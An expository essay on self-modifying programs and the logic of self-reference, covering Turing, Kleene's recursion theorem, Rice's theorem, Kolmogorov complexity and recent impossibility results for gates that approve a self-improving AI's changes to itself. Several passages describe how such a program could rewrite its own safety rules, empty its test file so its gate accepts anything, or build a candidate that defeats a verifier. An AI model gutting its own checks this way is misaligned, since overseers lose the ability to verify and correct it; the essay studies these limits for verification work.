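# Self-modifying programs and their original specification: what the logic of self-reference shows

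## Programs, specifications and proofs: what the question asks

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions while it runs. Assembly languages, which spell out a processor's instructions one by one, all allow this, as do some higher-level languages such as LISP. Reiter (1972) found it curious, in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, that theorists had paid so little attention to the practice. The usual mathematical models of computation treat the program as fixed, although Goldstine and von Neumann had already included a jump with a changeable destination in their early flowcharts.

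A program that can keep changing itself may eventually contain none of the code its authors wrote. Would it then still do what they specified, and could it have proved before each change that it would? The tools for answering these questions come mainly from mathematical logic: the work of Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene in the 1930s on what can be formally proved and computed, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about statements of the form "if this is provable, it is true".

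### Code as data

A program's text is data like any other to the machine that runs it. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing showed how to write any computing machine as a whole number. Each of his machines follows a table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under its reading head, a rule fixes what to print, where to move and which state to enter next. Turing spelled the rules out in six letters and a semicolon, then replaced each character with a digit from 1 to 7. A machine with four rules that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever becomes a 47-digit number.

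He then described a single universal machine that, given a description of any machine on its tape, computes what that machine would compute. It was the first example of an interpreter, a fixed machine or program that reads code and carries it out. The universal machine's own rules never change, but it can write on the tape, which holds everything specific to a given computation.

In a 1947 lecture on the design of an electronic computer, Turing listed "constructing an instruction and then obeying it" among the important ideas of programming. His example was a loop that computes the reciprocal of a number *a* by better and better approximations *u*. On each pass, the program adds 1 to the instruction at the loop's branch point if |1 − *au*| has fallen below 2⁻³¹, and 0 otherwise. Since the instruction is itself a number, adding 1 turns it into a different instruction, which takes the program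 out of the loop.

Ordinary processors still permit this. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) gives an example in which three bytes of memory, c6 01 02, encode an instruction to put the value 2 into a register. Another instruction writes ff over the first byte, and the processor now reads an instruction to push 2 onto the stack. A write is self-modifying only because its target holds code, so the same kind of write to a register changes no instruction.

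Self-modifying programs raise an apparent paradox, which Turing (1950) described for machines that learn. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so how can they change? He answered that the full rules of operation do not change, and that the rules that do are less pretentious ones with only "an ephemeral validity". In the byte example, the processor read ff the same way before and after the modification. In what follows, the interpreter stays fixed and the code changes.

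Just after such a write, memory holds a new program text, and the interpreter continues with that text and whatever data the old program left behind. The same computation would have followed if the old program had written the same text into empty memory and jumped to it. So self-modification amounts to building a successor, the program that runs after the change, and handing control to it. The only real difference is that a program that builds a separate successor may keep running alongside it.

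*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of reasoning about agents that are part of their own environment. It similarly treats an agent that learns, an agent that improves itself and an agent that builds a powerful tool as cases of one problem, which it calls robust delegation. The initial agent decides exactly what successor to make, but after the handover the successor has the power because it is more intelligent.

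A program can obtain its own text without reading it out of memory. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, explains Kleene's standard construction, which shows that for any computable task that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, some program performs that task on its own text. The program computes its text during the first part of its run, rather than starting with it on the machine's tape. The simplest case is a program that prints itself, and Fenner mentions one in C that is 80 characters long.

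### Three things called the original specification

A specification is what a program is meant to satisfy, but people use "the original specification" for at least three things: the initial text, a property of the program's behaviour, and the criterion by which the program accepts changes to itself. A small example shows how these differ.

Suppose the authors write an insertion sort, which takes the entries of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. To compare two numbers, it calls a routine from a shared library that the authors did not write. The program may also propose changes to anything it uses, including its own code. Before a change takes effect, it must pass a gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects the change. This gate runs the changed program on a file of a thousand test lists, and accepts if every list comes out in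 order and the whole trial takes no longer than before.

One change replaces the insertion sort with a merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. This removes the authors' sorting text, but the program still sorts every list correctly and the gate works as before. A second change, made to the original program, swaps the library's comparison routine for a faster one that looks only at the last eight digits of each number. If no test list contains a longer number, the gate accepts the change. The authors' text and the criterion are unchanged, but the program now puts 100,000,000 before 5. A third change, also made to the original program, empties the file of test lists. The trial then finishes at once with no errors, so the gate accepts this change too. The program still sorts correctly, but its gate will now accept any later change.

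Any one of the three can also survive alone. Only the behaviour survives if the program adopts the merge sort and empties the test file. Only the criterion survives if a new routine looks up the answers to the thousand test lists and returns every other list unchanged. Only the text survives if the program makes both the library change and the test-file change.

That last case depends on what counts as "the text". If the library and the test file are included, keeping the whole text keeps everything else, because under a fixed interpreter the text determines what the program does. But the text can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. Turing observed that a description number belongs to at most one computable sequence, while every computable sequence has at least one description number. Adding an unused rule to his four-rule machine makes the number longer without changing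 the output. He also foresaw an extreme case in which a machine's instructions have "altered out of all recognition" and the machine still produces the kind of result its builders first wanted, but more efficiently.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI agents that propose updates to themselves, uses separate notation for the three. A program is a natural number *p*. Its behaviour is the function φ*ₚ* that it computes, which is a partial function because the program may run for ever on some inputs. A score *J*(*p*) measures how good the program really is, and a gate *V*(*p*, *q*) returns 1 to approve replacing *p* with *q* and 0 to refuse. For the sorter, *J*(*p*) could be 1 if *p* sorts every list and 0 otherwise, while *V* is the trial on a thousand lists. *V* must always halt with an answer, but *J* need not be computable, since no program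 can decide in general what other programs will do.

The behavioural property of a sorting program must require that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Without the second condition, a program that returns only zeros would satisfy it. Programmers often write such requirements as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before code C runs, then condition Q holds afterwards. This is not enough for machine code, which may change anything in memory, including itself. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) therefore adds a frame condition, which limits what may differ between the state before and the state after. A behavioural specification can therefore include a clause on whether the program may rewrite its own code.

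The criterion can be outside the program. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", and a teacher is outside the machine. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can be sure that it will not modify its original goals in undesirable ways. This danger is most like the case of the emptied test file, because an agent uses its goals to choose its changes, so a change of goals affects every later choice.

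### Theories, proofs and the predicate □

A proof can show that a program sorts every list, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many lists. For example, an insertion sort handles the empty list correctly, and if it has put the first *n* entries in order, then inserting the next one in its correct place leaves the first *n* + 1 entries in order. It therefore sorts lists of every length.

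A program can find or check such arguments only if they are formal. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them by fixed rules of inference. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a program must be able to list them. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may not be.

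Most of the examples come from two theories, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA has a few axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus an axiom of induction for every formula, which allows the step from *n* to *n* + 1 used above. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is much stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics. Both can express claims about programs, because programs, lists and whole computations can be coded as numbers.

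A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof in it is no evidence that the sentence is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false sentences.

Formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers too, and that lets a theory of arithmetic express facts about its own proofs. The provability predicate, written □, is the means. □φ is a formula of arithmetic which expresses that some number codes a proof of φ in the theory under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions that □ meets when the theory is PA:

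- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Roughly, PA can verify any actual proof, can chain proofs together, and can prove in general that whatever is provable is provably so. The first condition requires a proof of φ, so it does not let PA infer □φ just because φ is true.

None of the conditions allows the step from □φ back to φ. The soundness schema, which logicians call a reflection principle, allows it. The schema is the list of statements □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. It has to be a list because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, arithmetic has no formula that defines the set of its own true sentences, so "everything provable is true" cannot be a single statement of the language. If φ is "program *q* sorts every list", the instance is "if there is a proof that *q* sorts every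 list, then *q* sorts every list". If φ is 0 = 1, the instance amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent. Löb's theorem determines exactly which instances a theory can prove about itself.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic (seven simple axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication) and whose axioms a program can list. Every such theory leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted, and a program can construct that sentence from a description of the theory. Gödel's own version needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency to show that the theory does not refute his sentence. Fenner states the result for programs. If the theory is sound, some program runs for ever but the theory cannot prove that it does.

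The second theorem needs a little more arithmetic. The standard proofs assume primitive recursive arithmetic, which lies between Robinson arithmetic and PA. A consistent theory that contains this much arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, does not prove its own consistency, written ¬□(0 = 1). Here □ must satisfy conditions like the three above. This requirement matters because Rosser devised an artificial provability predicate that picks out the same theorems as the usual one in any consistent theory, and with that predicate a theory can prove its own "consistency".

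Any sentence that one theory leaves open can be proved in another that takes it as an axiom, so neither theorem implies that some truth is unprovable in every theory. The enlarged theory, if it is still consistent and a program can still list its axioms, leaves some other sentence open. The theorems also don't cover all of mathematics. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete, meaning that it settles every sentence in its language, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers. The second theorem also allows convincing proofs of a theory's consistency from outside that theory. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936, using a form of induction that PA cannot justify. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory would have one too.

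The second theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement to PA as an axiom gives another consistent theory. But the axiom is false, and the new theory uses it to prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt, although the program never does.

Consistency is enough to ensure that the Π1 statements a theory proves are true, provided the theory contains Robinson arithmetic. A Π1 statement says that every natural number passes some mechanical check, as "this program never halts" does. If such a statement is false, some number fails the check and Robinson arithmetic can prove that it fails, so any theory that contains this arithmetic and also proves the statement is inconsistent. "The sorter never returns a list out of order" is a Π1 statement, but "the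 sorter halts on every list" is not, at least as it stands, because it sets no limit on how long the sorter may take.

### The question in three parts

The question about self-modifying programs now separates into three. First, which programs can self-modification reach, and could the original programmers have written all of them directly? Second, can anything guarantee that a chosen property of the program's behaviour will survive the changes? Third, can the program itself prove, in a theory it already uses, that its successor will have that property? The second and third questions differ because a successor can be correct even if its predecessor has no proof of it. For example, the sorter that switches to merge sort sorts correctly whether or not it first proved that it would.

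## Why self-modification adds no computing power

A program that rewrites itself cannot compute anything that an ordinary, unchanging program could not. Reiter took this for granted and stated it without proof. The proof is short and also shows in what sense the first program determines everything that comes after it.

### The simulation argument

An interpreter can run a self-modifying program *p* by repeatedly reading *p*'s current text, carrying out the next instruction and, if that instruction writes to the code, changing the text. These steps are mechanical, so the interpreter can be an ordinary program *U* that never alters its own instructions. *U* keeps *p*'s text in an array, alongside *p*'s other data, so when *p* overwrites one of its instructions, *U* only changes an entry in the array. With *p*'s starting text built in as a constant, *U* becomes an ordinary program that gives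 the same output as *p* on every input, and runs for ever whenever *p* does.

*A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* studies malware that changes its own code so that scanners cannot recognise it. The paper gives a precise account of how self-modifying programs run and shows how to construct a non-modifying equivalent, so self-modification adds no computing power. It doesn't remove any either. In *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete*, Morse (2018) describes a machine whose instructions only modify other instructions but which can still compute whatever a Turing machine can.

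The fixed program may be slower, because *U* has to decode each instruction of *p* before executing it. A fixed program can do without the interpreter, but it may then be much larger. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* proves this for pushdown systems, a simplified model of programs with a stack that tracks procedure calls. Each state of the converted system pairs an old state with the set of rules then in force. Since *n* rules have 2ⁿ subsets, the converted system can be exponentially larger than the original.

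### Self-modifying flowcharts

The simulation argument uses a powerful interpreter with as much memory as it needs. Reiter asked whether self-modification adds anything to a much weaker kind of program, flowcharts called Ianov schemas. These contain operations such as A and B and yes-or-no tests such as p and q, but no variables. The schemas don't specify what the operations do or what the tests examine, so Reiter could compare programs only by the order of events. He counted two programs as equivalent if they can produce the same sequences of operations and test results.

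He added two kinds of modifying instruction. One sets a label variable, LV, which holds the destination of a jump. The other replaces what a given instruction does, though not where it goes next. The replacement can itself be a modifying instruction. His first example has eight instructions:

- L0: set LV to L1, go to L3
- L3: do A, go to L4
- L4: if p, go to L2, otherwise go to LV
- L2: make L1 do C, go to L5
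- L1: make L3 set LV to L2, go to L5
- L5: do B, go to L6
- L6: if q, go to L3, otherwise go to L7
- L7: do H, go to L7

The program first does A and tests p. If p holds, L2 changes L1 so that L1 does C. From then on the program repeats one loop, in which it does B, tests q, does A, tests p, and does C if p failed.

If p fails the first time, the program jumps to L1 before anything has changed it, and L1 removes A from the program. The loop is now just B, a test of q and a test of p. The test of p no longer matters, because LV also leads to L2. In either case the program leaves its loop when q fails, and then does H forever. So an equivalent fixed flowchart does A, tests p, and has a separate loop for each result.

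Reiter's general method for finding such a flowchart is node splitting. He defines the program's state as the current value of each label variable together with what each non-test instruction currently does. The number of possible states is finite because every replacement already appears somewhere in the original text. Whenever execution can reach an instruction in two different states, the method makes a separate copy for each. L3, for example, gets some copies that do A and others that only set LV. Each copy does only one thing, so its content never has to change, and Reiter can delete the modifying instructions. The process must end because no instruction can have more copies than there are states.

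Algorithms can decide whether an ordinary Ianov schema halts and whether two such schemas are equivalent. The same algorithms work for self-modifying schemas once these are converted to ordinary ones. Reiter notes that the result still holds if programs may also replace tests, erase instructions, or create instructions already written out in their text.

A self-modifying program that can grow without limit may have no equivalent among finite flowcharts without variables. An instruction that generates a label never used before makes such growth possible. For example, a program can test q repeatedly and add another "do A" to a chain of instructions each time q holds. When q fails, the program runs the chain and then does H. If q held *n* − 1 times, A occurs *n* times. No finite flowchart without variables can do this, because it cannot keep count of arbitrarily many tests. An ordinary program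 can do it with a counter that goes up by 1 whenever q holds and determines how many times A is repeated. The self-modifying program is therefore outside Ianov's class of flowcharts, but what it does is still computable.

### Programs that work on their own text

These flowcharts modify single instructions by name. A program that redesigns itself needs its whole text, which Kleene's construction lets it compute. Self-printing programs, known as quines, show how. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give one in Python, which without its type annotation reads:

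`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The string `c` is a template for the whole line. Python's `%` operation puts a quoted copy of `c` where the template has `%r`, and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The output is exactly the line above. The quine uses `c` both as the template and as the text to insert, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself as a proper part, which is impossible for a finite text.

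The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem. If *A* is a program that takes a program text *r* and some other data *w*, then some program *R*, given only *w*, does what *A* does with *R*'s text and *w*. Fenner proves it with a program *F*, which takes any program *M* and writes out the following program:

*On input w, run M on M's text and let r be the output. Then run A on r and w.*

When *F* runs on its own text, it writes out a program *R*. By construction, *R* begins by running *F* on *F*'s text. This is the same computation that produced *R*, so its result *r* is the text of *R*. *R* then runs *A* on its own text and *w*, as required.

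An equivalent form of the theorem, due to Hartley Rogers, applies more directly to self-modification. Let *f* be any computable rule that turns every program text into another. Then some program *R* behaves exactly as *f*(*R*) does. However drastic an automatic rewriting rule is, it leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. That program need not be useful, since it may run for ever both before and after the rewriting.

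### Every text is reachable, but each program takes one course

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct what they call an introspective program, which formally models self-improving AI systems. The program obtains its own text and simulates itself for at most *T* steps, so the simulation always ends. An evaluator *V* turns the record of the simulation into a verdict, and a modifier *M* uses the verdict and the text to write the program's successor. With a suitable evaluator and modifier, the program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

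Their Theorem A1 states that such a program can reach every possible source code through finitely many self-modifications. The program must start in standard form, which consists of a body and an encoded description of that body, from which the program can reconstruct its full text. The body contains a kernel that does the copying and simulating, a block of settings that specifies *M*, *V*, *T* and the starting point of execution, and an arbitrary payload. The series of changes must also be viable, meaning that every program in it except the last is an introspective program in standard form. The last can be any text, even one that does nothing.

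To reach a text *t*, the proof first uses a modifier that works through all possible payloads, shortest first, until the payload is *t*. It then uses a modifier that outputs *t* whatever it receives. The second modifier could have produced *t* by itself in one step. Replacing the kernel takes more care if the program must keep working throughout, because the kernel makes the changes. The program copies the new kernel into the payload, changes the starting point so that the new kernel runs next, and then overwrites the old one, which is no longer in use.

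The theorem is too strong as stated. The paper defines a self-modification as a step in which the program applies the modifier already in its settings, but the proof introduces two new ones. A program whose modifier returns the text unchanged meets every condition for standard form but never reaches any text except its own. The proof does establish that for every *t*, some choice of modifier leads to *t*.

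The same qualification applies to a corollary about safety rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no rule in a program's text is unconditionally guaranteed to survive unless something outside the program enforces it, because the program can rewrite both the rule and the evaluator that protects it. No part of the text is unwritable, but a rule can still survive without outside enforcement. Suppose the first modifier changes only the payload and copies everything else, including itself, into the successor. Every later program then has the same modifier and does the same, so a rule stored outside the payload lasts for ever. Whether the rule survives depends on what the first program does, so the fact that other programs could erase it is no evidence that this one will.

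Theorem A1 is therefore consistent with the simulation argument. Given the right first program, a program's text can turn into any other text. But once the first program and its inputs are settled, only one sequence of texts can follow, because each step depends only on the current contents of memory and the next input. This is true even of a program that eventually replaces every line and goal its authors gave it. A fixed interpreter, their original text and the inputs are enough to produce the outcome, even if they didn't intend it or couldn't have foreseen it.

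### How much information a later program can contain

The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*s*) of a text *s* measures this dependence. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that starts with a blank memory, prints *s* and halts. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) gives the example of a string of *n* ones, which has a complexity of about log *n*. A program can print it by containing *n* and an instruction to print that many ones, and writing *n* takes 20 bits when *n* is a million. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. Using a different programming language changes these values by at most a constant.

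Let *p*₀ be the first program and *p*ₜ the program text in memory after *t* steps without any input. One way to print *p*ₜ is to combine a shortest description of *p*₀, a shortest description of *t*, and the instruction "run this program for this many steps, then print its current text". The instruction has the same length *c* for every program and every *t*. Therefore

*K*(*p*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*p*₀) + *K*(*t*) + *c*.

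(This assumes the usual version of *K*, in which each description marks its own end so that one can follow another unambiguously.) Writing the number *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, plus a few to mark the end. After a trillion steps, that is about 40 bits and a small overhead. By then a self-modifying program's text may be many times longer than it was at the start, but if the program has received no input, the new text contains almost no information that was not in the original.

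The term *K*(*t*) is small, but the bound would be false without it. The modifier that works through all payloads is a short program, yet it eventually produces every string, including strings as irregular as coin tosses. It needs around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ modifications to reach a typical string of 1,000 bits, and a number that large can take about 1,000 bits to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky overlooks this in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he writes that no closed system can increase in Kolmogorov complexity. His main example is still correct. In it, a program simulates the evolution of a vast number of organisms for a set number of generations and prints the winner. The winner's complexity can exceed the program's by at most a constant, because the program already specifies when to stop.

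*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) warns against dismissing the term just because logarithms grow slowly. One second in the system under study may correspond to an exponential number of steps in its computer model, in which case the contribution of time can grow polynomially.

Inputs add another term. If *x*ₜ is a record of everything that the program has received by step *t*, and when, then the same argument gives

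*K*(*p*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*p*₀) + *K*(*x*ₜ) + *K*(*t*) + *c*.

Suppose a program has a complexity of one million bits at the start and three million a trillion steps later. Apart from the constant and about 50 bits to specify the number of steps, the other two million bits must have come from its inputs, which include any random numbers from the hardware. The complexity of the inputs matters, not their length. Yudkowsky points out that a few million random changes to the simulated organisms would greatly increase the complexity of the whole system. Changes chosen by a simple criterion would add little more than the length of that criterion. The same reasoning applies to any axioms that a program adds to the theory it uses.

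None of this sets a comparable limit on how good a program can become. A random string has the greatest complexity for its length and is usually worthless as a program. When the sorter replaces its insertion sort with a merge sort, it sorts long lists much faster, whether the complexity of its text goes up or down. A program that correctly decides whether every program up to a given size halts must have roughly that much complexity itself. Yudkowsky was replying to an argument that uses this fact to claim that a closed program cannot improve itself. The argument infers that a program with more complexity can solve more of these halting problems, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on what a program of a given complexity can do, and most programs come nowhere near it. A program could raise its own limit by storing random bits and still solve no new problems.

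A program also cannot always find the short descriptions that *K* refers to. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove a closely related result, that no program can reduce every program it receives to the shortest one with the same behaviour. If one could, another program could use it to list infinitely many of these shortest programs. A program *R* could then obtain its own text, search the list for a program longer than itself, and imitate that program. *R* would behave the same way as the listed program but be shorter, so the listed program could not have been the shortest. A self-modifying program therefore has no general method for making itself as short as possible.

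### When the changes come from outside

All these results assume that the interpreter stays fixed. Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979, excerpted in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*) that some level always stays fixed. People change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, but the neurons underneath, which he calls the "inviolate substrate", go on working in the same way. When a LISP program alters its own structure and so seems to program itself, the only program running at the level below is the LISP interpreter, and the alterations are changes in its data.

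In practice a LISP interpreter is software too, and another program may be able to overwrite it. The fixed level is then the processor, or ultimately the laws of physics. Hofstadter's point holds for every change a system makes to itself, because the rules of the lowest level govern how the change happens. But somebody outside the system could still open the machine and give it different rules.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, worked out what such an outsider could add. They began with Turing machines that receive and produce endless streams of data. This interaction alone adds no computing power, because each step is still computable from the machine's current state and input. They then let an outside agent halt the machine, replace its table of rules and restart it with its data intact. The agent's choices need not follow any computable pattern.

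They proved that these machines are exactly as powerful as interactive machines with advice. Advice is a table with one entry for each whole number, and at time *t* the machine may look up any entry up to the *t*-th. The table need not be computable.

Such a machine can solve a version of the halting problem. Its input lists all Turing machines in order of length, and it must decide which of them halt when given their own descriptions. No machine with fixed rules can do this for the whole list. For each length *n*, suppose the table identifies the slowest machine of that length, meaning the one that runs for the most steps on its own description before halting. To test another machine of length *n*, the interactive machine simulates both side by side. If the machine being tested has halted by the time the slowest one halts, the answer is yes. Otherwise the answer is no, because any machine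 of that length that runs longer never halts.

The extra power exists only over an endless run. By any given moment the agent has made finitely many changes, and the original programmers could have written all of them into the first program, each with the time at which it should take effect. But if the infinite series of changes has no computable pattern, no finite program can encode all of it.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2002), in *The Emergent Computational Potential of Evolving Artificial Living Systems*, stress that their theorem offers no way to obtain the advice. Their machines solve no undecidable problem unless the environment happens to supply the right inputs. Even if those inputs arrived, a program would have trouble recognising them. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes to show whether each Turing machine halts. A program could confirm that a machine halts by running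 it until it stops, but it has no general way to confirm that a machine never halts. It could use the light's answers about those machines only if its programmers had built it to trust the light.

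## Whether an automatic check can tell which changes keep the specification

No automatic check, however elaborate, can approve every possible change that keeps a program sorting correctly and reject every change that doesn't. Before each change took effect, the sorter's gate tested it on a thousand lists, yet the gate approved a comparison routine that compared only the last eight digits of each number. A longer test file would have caught that fault, but the gate would still have wrongly approved or rejected some other possible change.

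### Rice's theorem

The general result behind this is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. East Carolina University's *17.11 Rice's Theorem* states that no algorithm can decide which programs belong to a set that respects equivalence, unless the set contains every program or none. Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there. A set respects equivalence if, whenever it contains a program, it also contains every equivalent program. The set of programs that sort every list respects equivalence, but the set of programs with at most a hundred instructions does not.

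The proof is easy to follow for sorting. Given any program *M* and any input *w*, we can write a new program that first runs *M* on *w*, ignores the result, and then merge sorts its own input. If *M* halts on *w*, the new program sorts every list. If *M* runs for ever, the new program never returns anything. An algorithm that could recognise sorting programs could therefore decide whether *M* halts on *w*, and no algorithm can do that for every *M* and *w*.

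On the Alignment Forum, *Rice's Theorem* concludes that no fully general procedure can check whether code is free of bugs. It adds that running a program is, in general, the best way to learn about its output. This is too pessimistic about particular programs, since the induction argument for insertion sort didn't require running it.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate refuses it

Moser and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to gates. They call a gate *V* sound if it approves replacing *p* with *q* only when *q* scores higher, *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), and complete if it approves every replacement that scores higher. Their Theorem 1 shows that no gate is both, even for a very simple score where *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p* halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

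Let *p* be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. For any gate *V*, Kleene's recursion theorem gives a program *q* that obtains its own text and runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*). This program outputs 0 if *V* approves and 1 if *V* refuses, and it always halts because *V* does. Approving *q* is a mistake because *q* then scores no better than *p*, and refusing it is a mistake because *q* then scores 1.

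The same construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. If the task is sorting, *p* could return every list unchanged. The candidate *q* would run the gate, then return lists unchanged if the gate approved and sort them with merge sort if it refused.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, once *p* is fixed, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. The proof adds a method for writing the troublesome candidate, *q*, from the gate's own code. The gate's designers could make an exception for *q*. If the old gate refused *q*, then *q* is an improvement, and a new gate that lists *q* as an exception would correctly approve it. But the new gate has different code, so the same method produces another candidate that defeats it.

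A gate that always halts might still manage the easier task of finding one improvement among many proposals. Moser and colleagues define a searcher that receives *p* and the code of a program that generates proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the proposals include one, and otherwise report that it found none.

Theorem 2 shows that no searcher can do this for every generator. The proof uses a generator that lists a program *q* first and then *p* repeatedly. This *q* runs the searcher on the generator's code and outputs 0 if the searcher chooses *q* and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses *q*, its choice scores 0. If it doesn't, it misses *q*, which is then the only improvement on the list.

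Moser and colleagues have formalised both theorems, and the positive Theorem 3 below, in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Random, secret and changing gates

The candidate *q* works because it can compute the gate's answer in advance. Flipping coins does not free a gate from Theorem 1 if the gate must halt however the coins fall and have at most a one-in-three chance of error on each pair. Such a gate would have only finitely many possible runs on any given pair, because by König's lemma a branching tree with finitely many branches at each point and no endless path is finite. An ordinary program could go through all the runs, compute the exact probability of approval, and approve if it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which Theorem 1 rules out.

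Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from following the recipe, but the bad candidate still exists, so the gate's guarantee is still false. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because each approval or refusal gives the proposer information about the gate. And when the gate is part of a self-modifying program's own text, the program can read it.

A gate may also have a memory that changes between decisions. In any particular memory state, the gate is an ordinary gate, so Theorem 1 supplies a candidate on which it fails in that state. Moser and colleagues exempt a gate that consults a human, because it is not a computable procedure in their sense. The theorem doesn't apply to such a gate, but this is no evidence that the human would judge correctly.

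### Gates that demand a proof

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete. A more useful sound gate requires each proposal to include a proof, in a fixed theory, that *q* scores higher than *p*. Checking the proof is mechanical and always ends. If the theory is sound, so is the gate. The Gödel machine has a gate of this kind.

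Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every pair the gate would ever approve by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list every pair (*p*, *q*) in which *q* scores higher than *p*. That list would include every *p* that scores 0, and a program can list those that score 1 by running programs for longer and longer. Together, the two lists would determine every program's score, which no program can do. So the gate must miss some of these pairs. If it missed only finitely many, a program could add them to the list of approved pairs and complete the impossible list.

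With this score, however, the only difficulty is establishing the old program's score, since proving that *p* scores 0 may mean proving that it never halts. Once *p* is known to score 0, every improvement *q* has a certificate, the number of steps after which *q* outputs 1. The gate can check it by running *q* for that many steps. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the gate in that theorem has to decide from the two programs' texts alone, without a certificate.

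Other specifications are harder to certify. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) shows which properties of visible behaviour have a checkable certificate for every program that has them. These are the properties that a finite record of events can establish, provided a program can list the records that do so. One example is "returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2", which a single run establishes.

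Test runs cannot confirm that a program never returns a list out of order, because the next run could always break the property, although a single run can prove a violation. "Sorts every list" is harder to check, because even a violation may have no finite evidence that proves it. A program that has not answered yet might still be working. Adding a deadline to the specification, such as a maximum number of steps for each length of list, removes this difficulty, because every violation then shows up in one run of limited length. The property also becomes a Π1 statement, so a proof in a consistent theory is enough to establish that it holds.

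Pérez-Acle also shows how to find, for a rule that forbids some operation, a harmless program that a given sound gate will never approve. The program searches through all possible certificates for one that would make the gate approve the program itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the gate would approve a program that breaks the rule. Since the gate is sound, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the program is harmless.

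The harmless program is only a fixed amount longer than the gate. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple gates of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its gate.

A less contrived program tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and it never performed the operation, but a sound gate could approve it only with a proof of the conjecture.

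Even so, a check that requires proof can reject far fewer safe changes than one that classifies changes by their measured features. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares the two for changes to numerical parameters. A classifier approves a change when its features resemble those of safe changes. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, the classifier can avoid approving unsafe changes only by rejecting every change.

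Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the classifier may approve only one unsafe change in a million. It will approve only about 87 of every million safe changes. A proof-based gate that can verify half of the safe changes will approve 500,000 of every million, and no unsafe ones. Scrivens's example of such a gate approves any change small enough that the parameters cannot reach an unsafe setting.

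### Deadlines make checking possible

A gate can be both sound and complete if the score has a time limit. Let *J*ₜ(*p*) be 1 if *p* outputs 1 on input 0 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. Theorem 3 of Moser and colleagues adds a limit on the number of proposals and on the time spent generating each. A searcher can then run each proposal for *T* steps and return the first that beats the current program. The limits can depend on *p* and on the generator, provided the searcher can compute them beforehand.

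The self-defeating candidate fails here because it runs out of time. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, *q* must first run the searcher to the end. But the searcher simulates *q*, and each simulated step takes the searcher at least one step. To finish within *T* steps, *q* would have to simulate its own full run and still have time left to answer, which is impossible. So *q* scores 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it.

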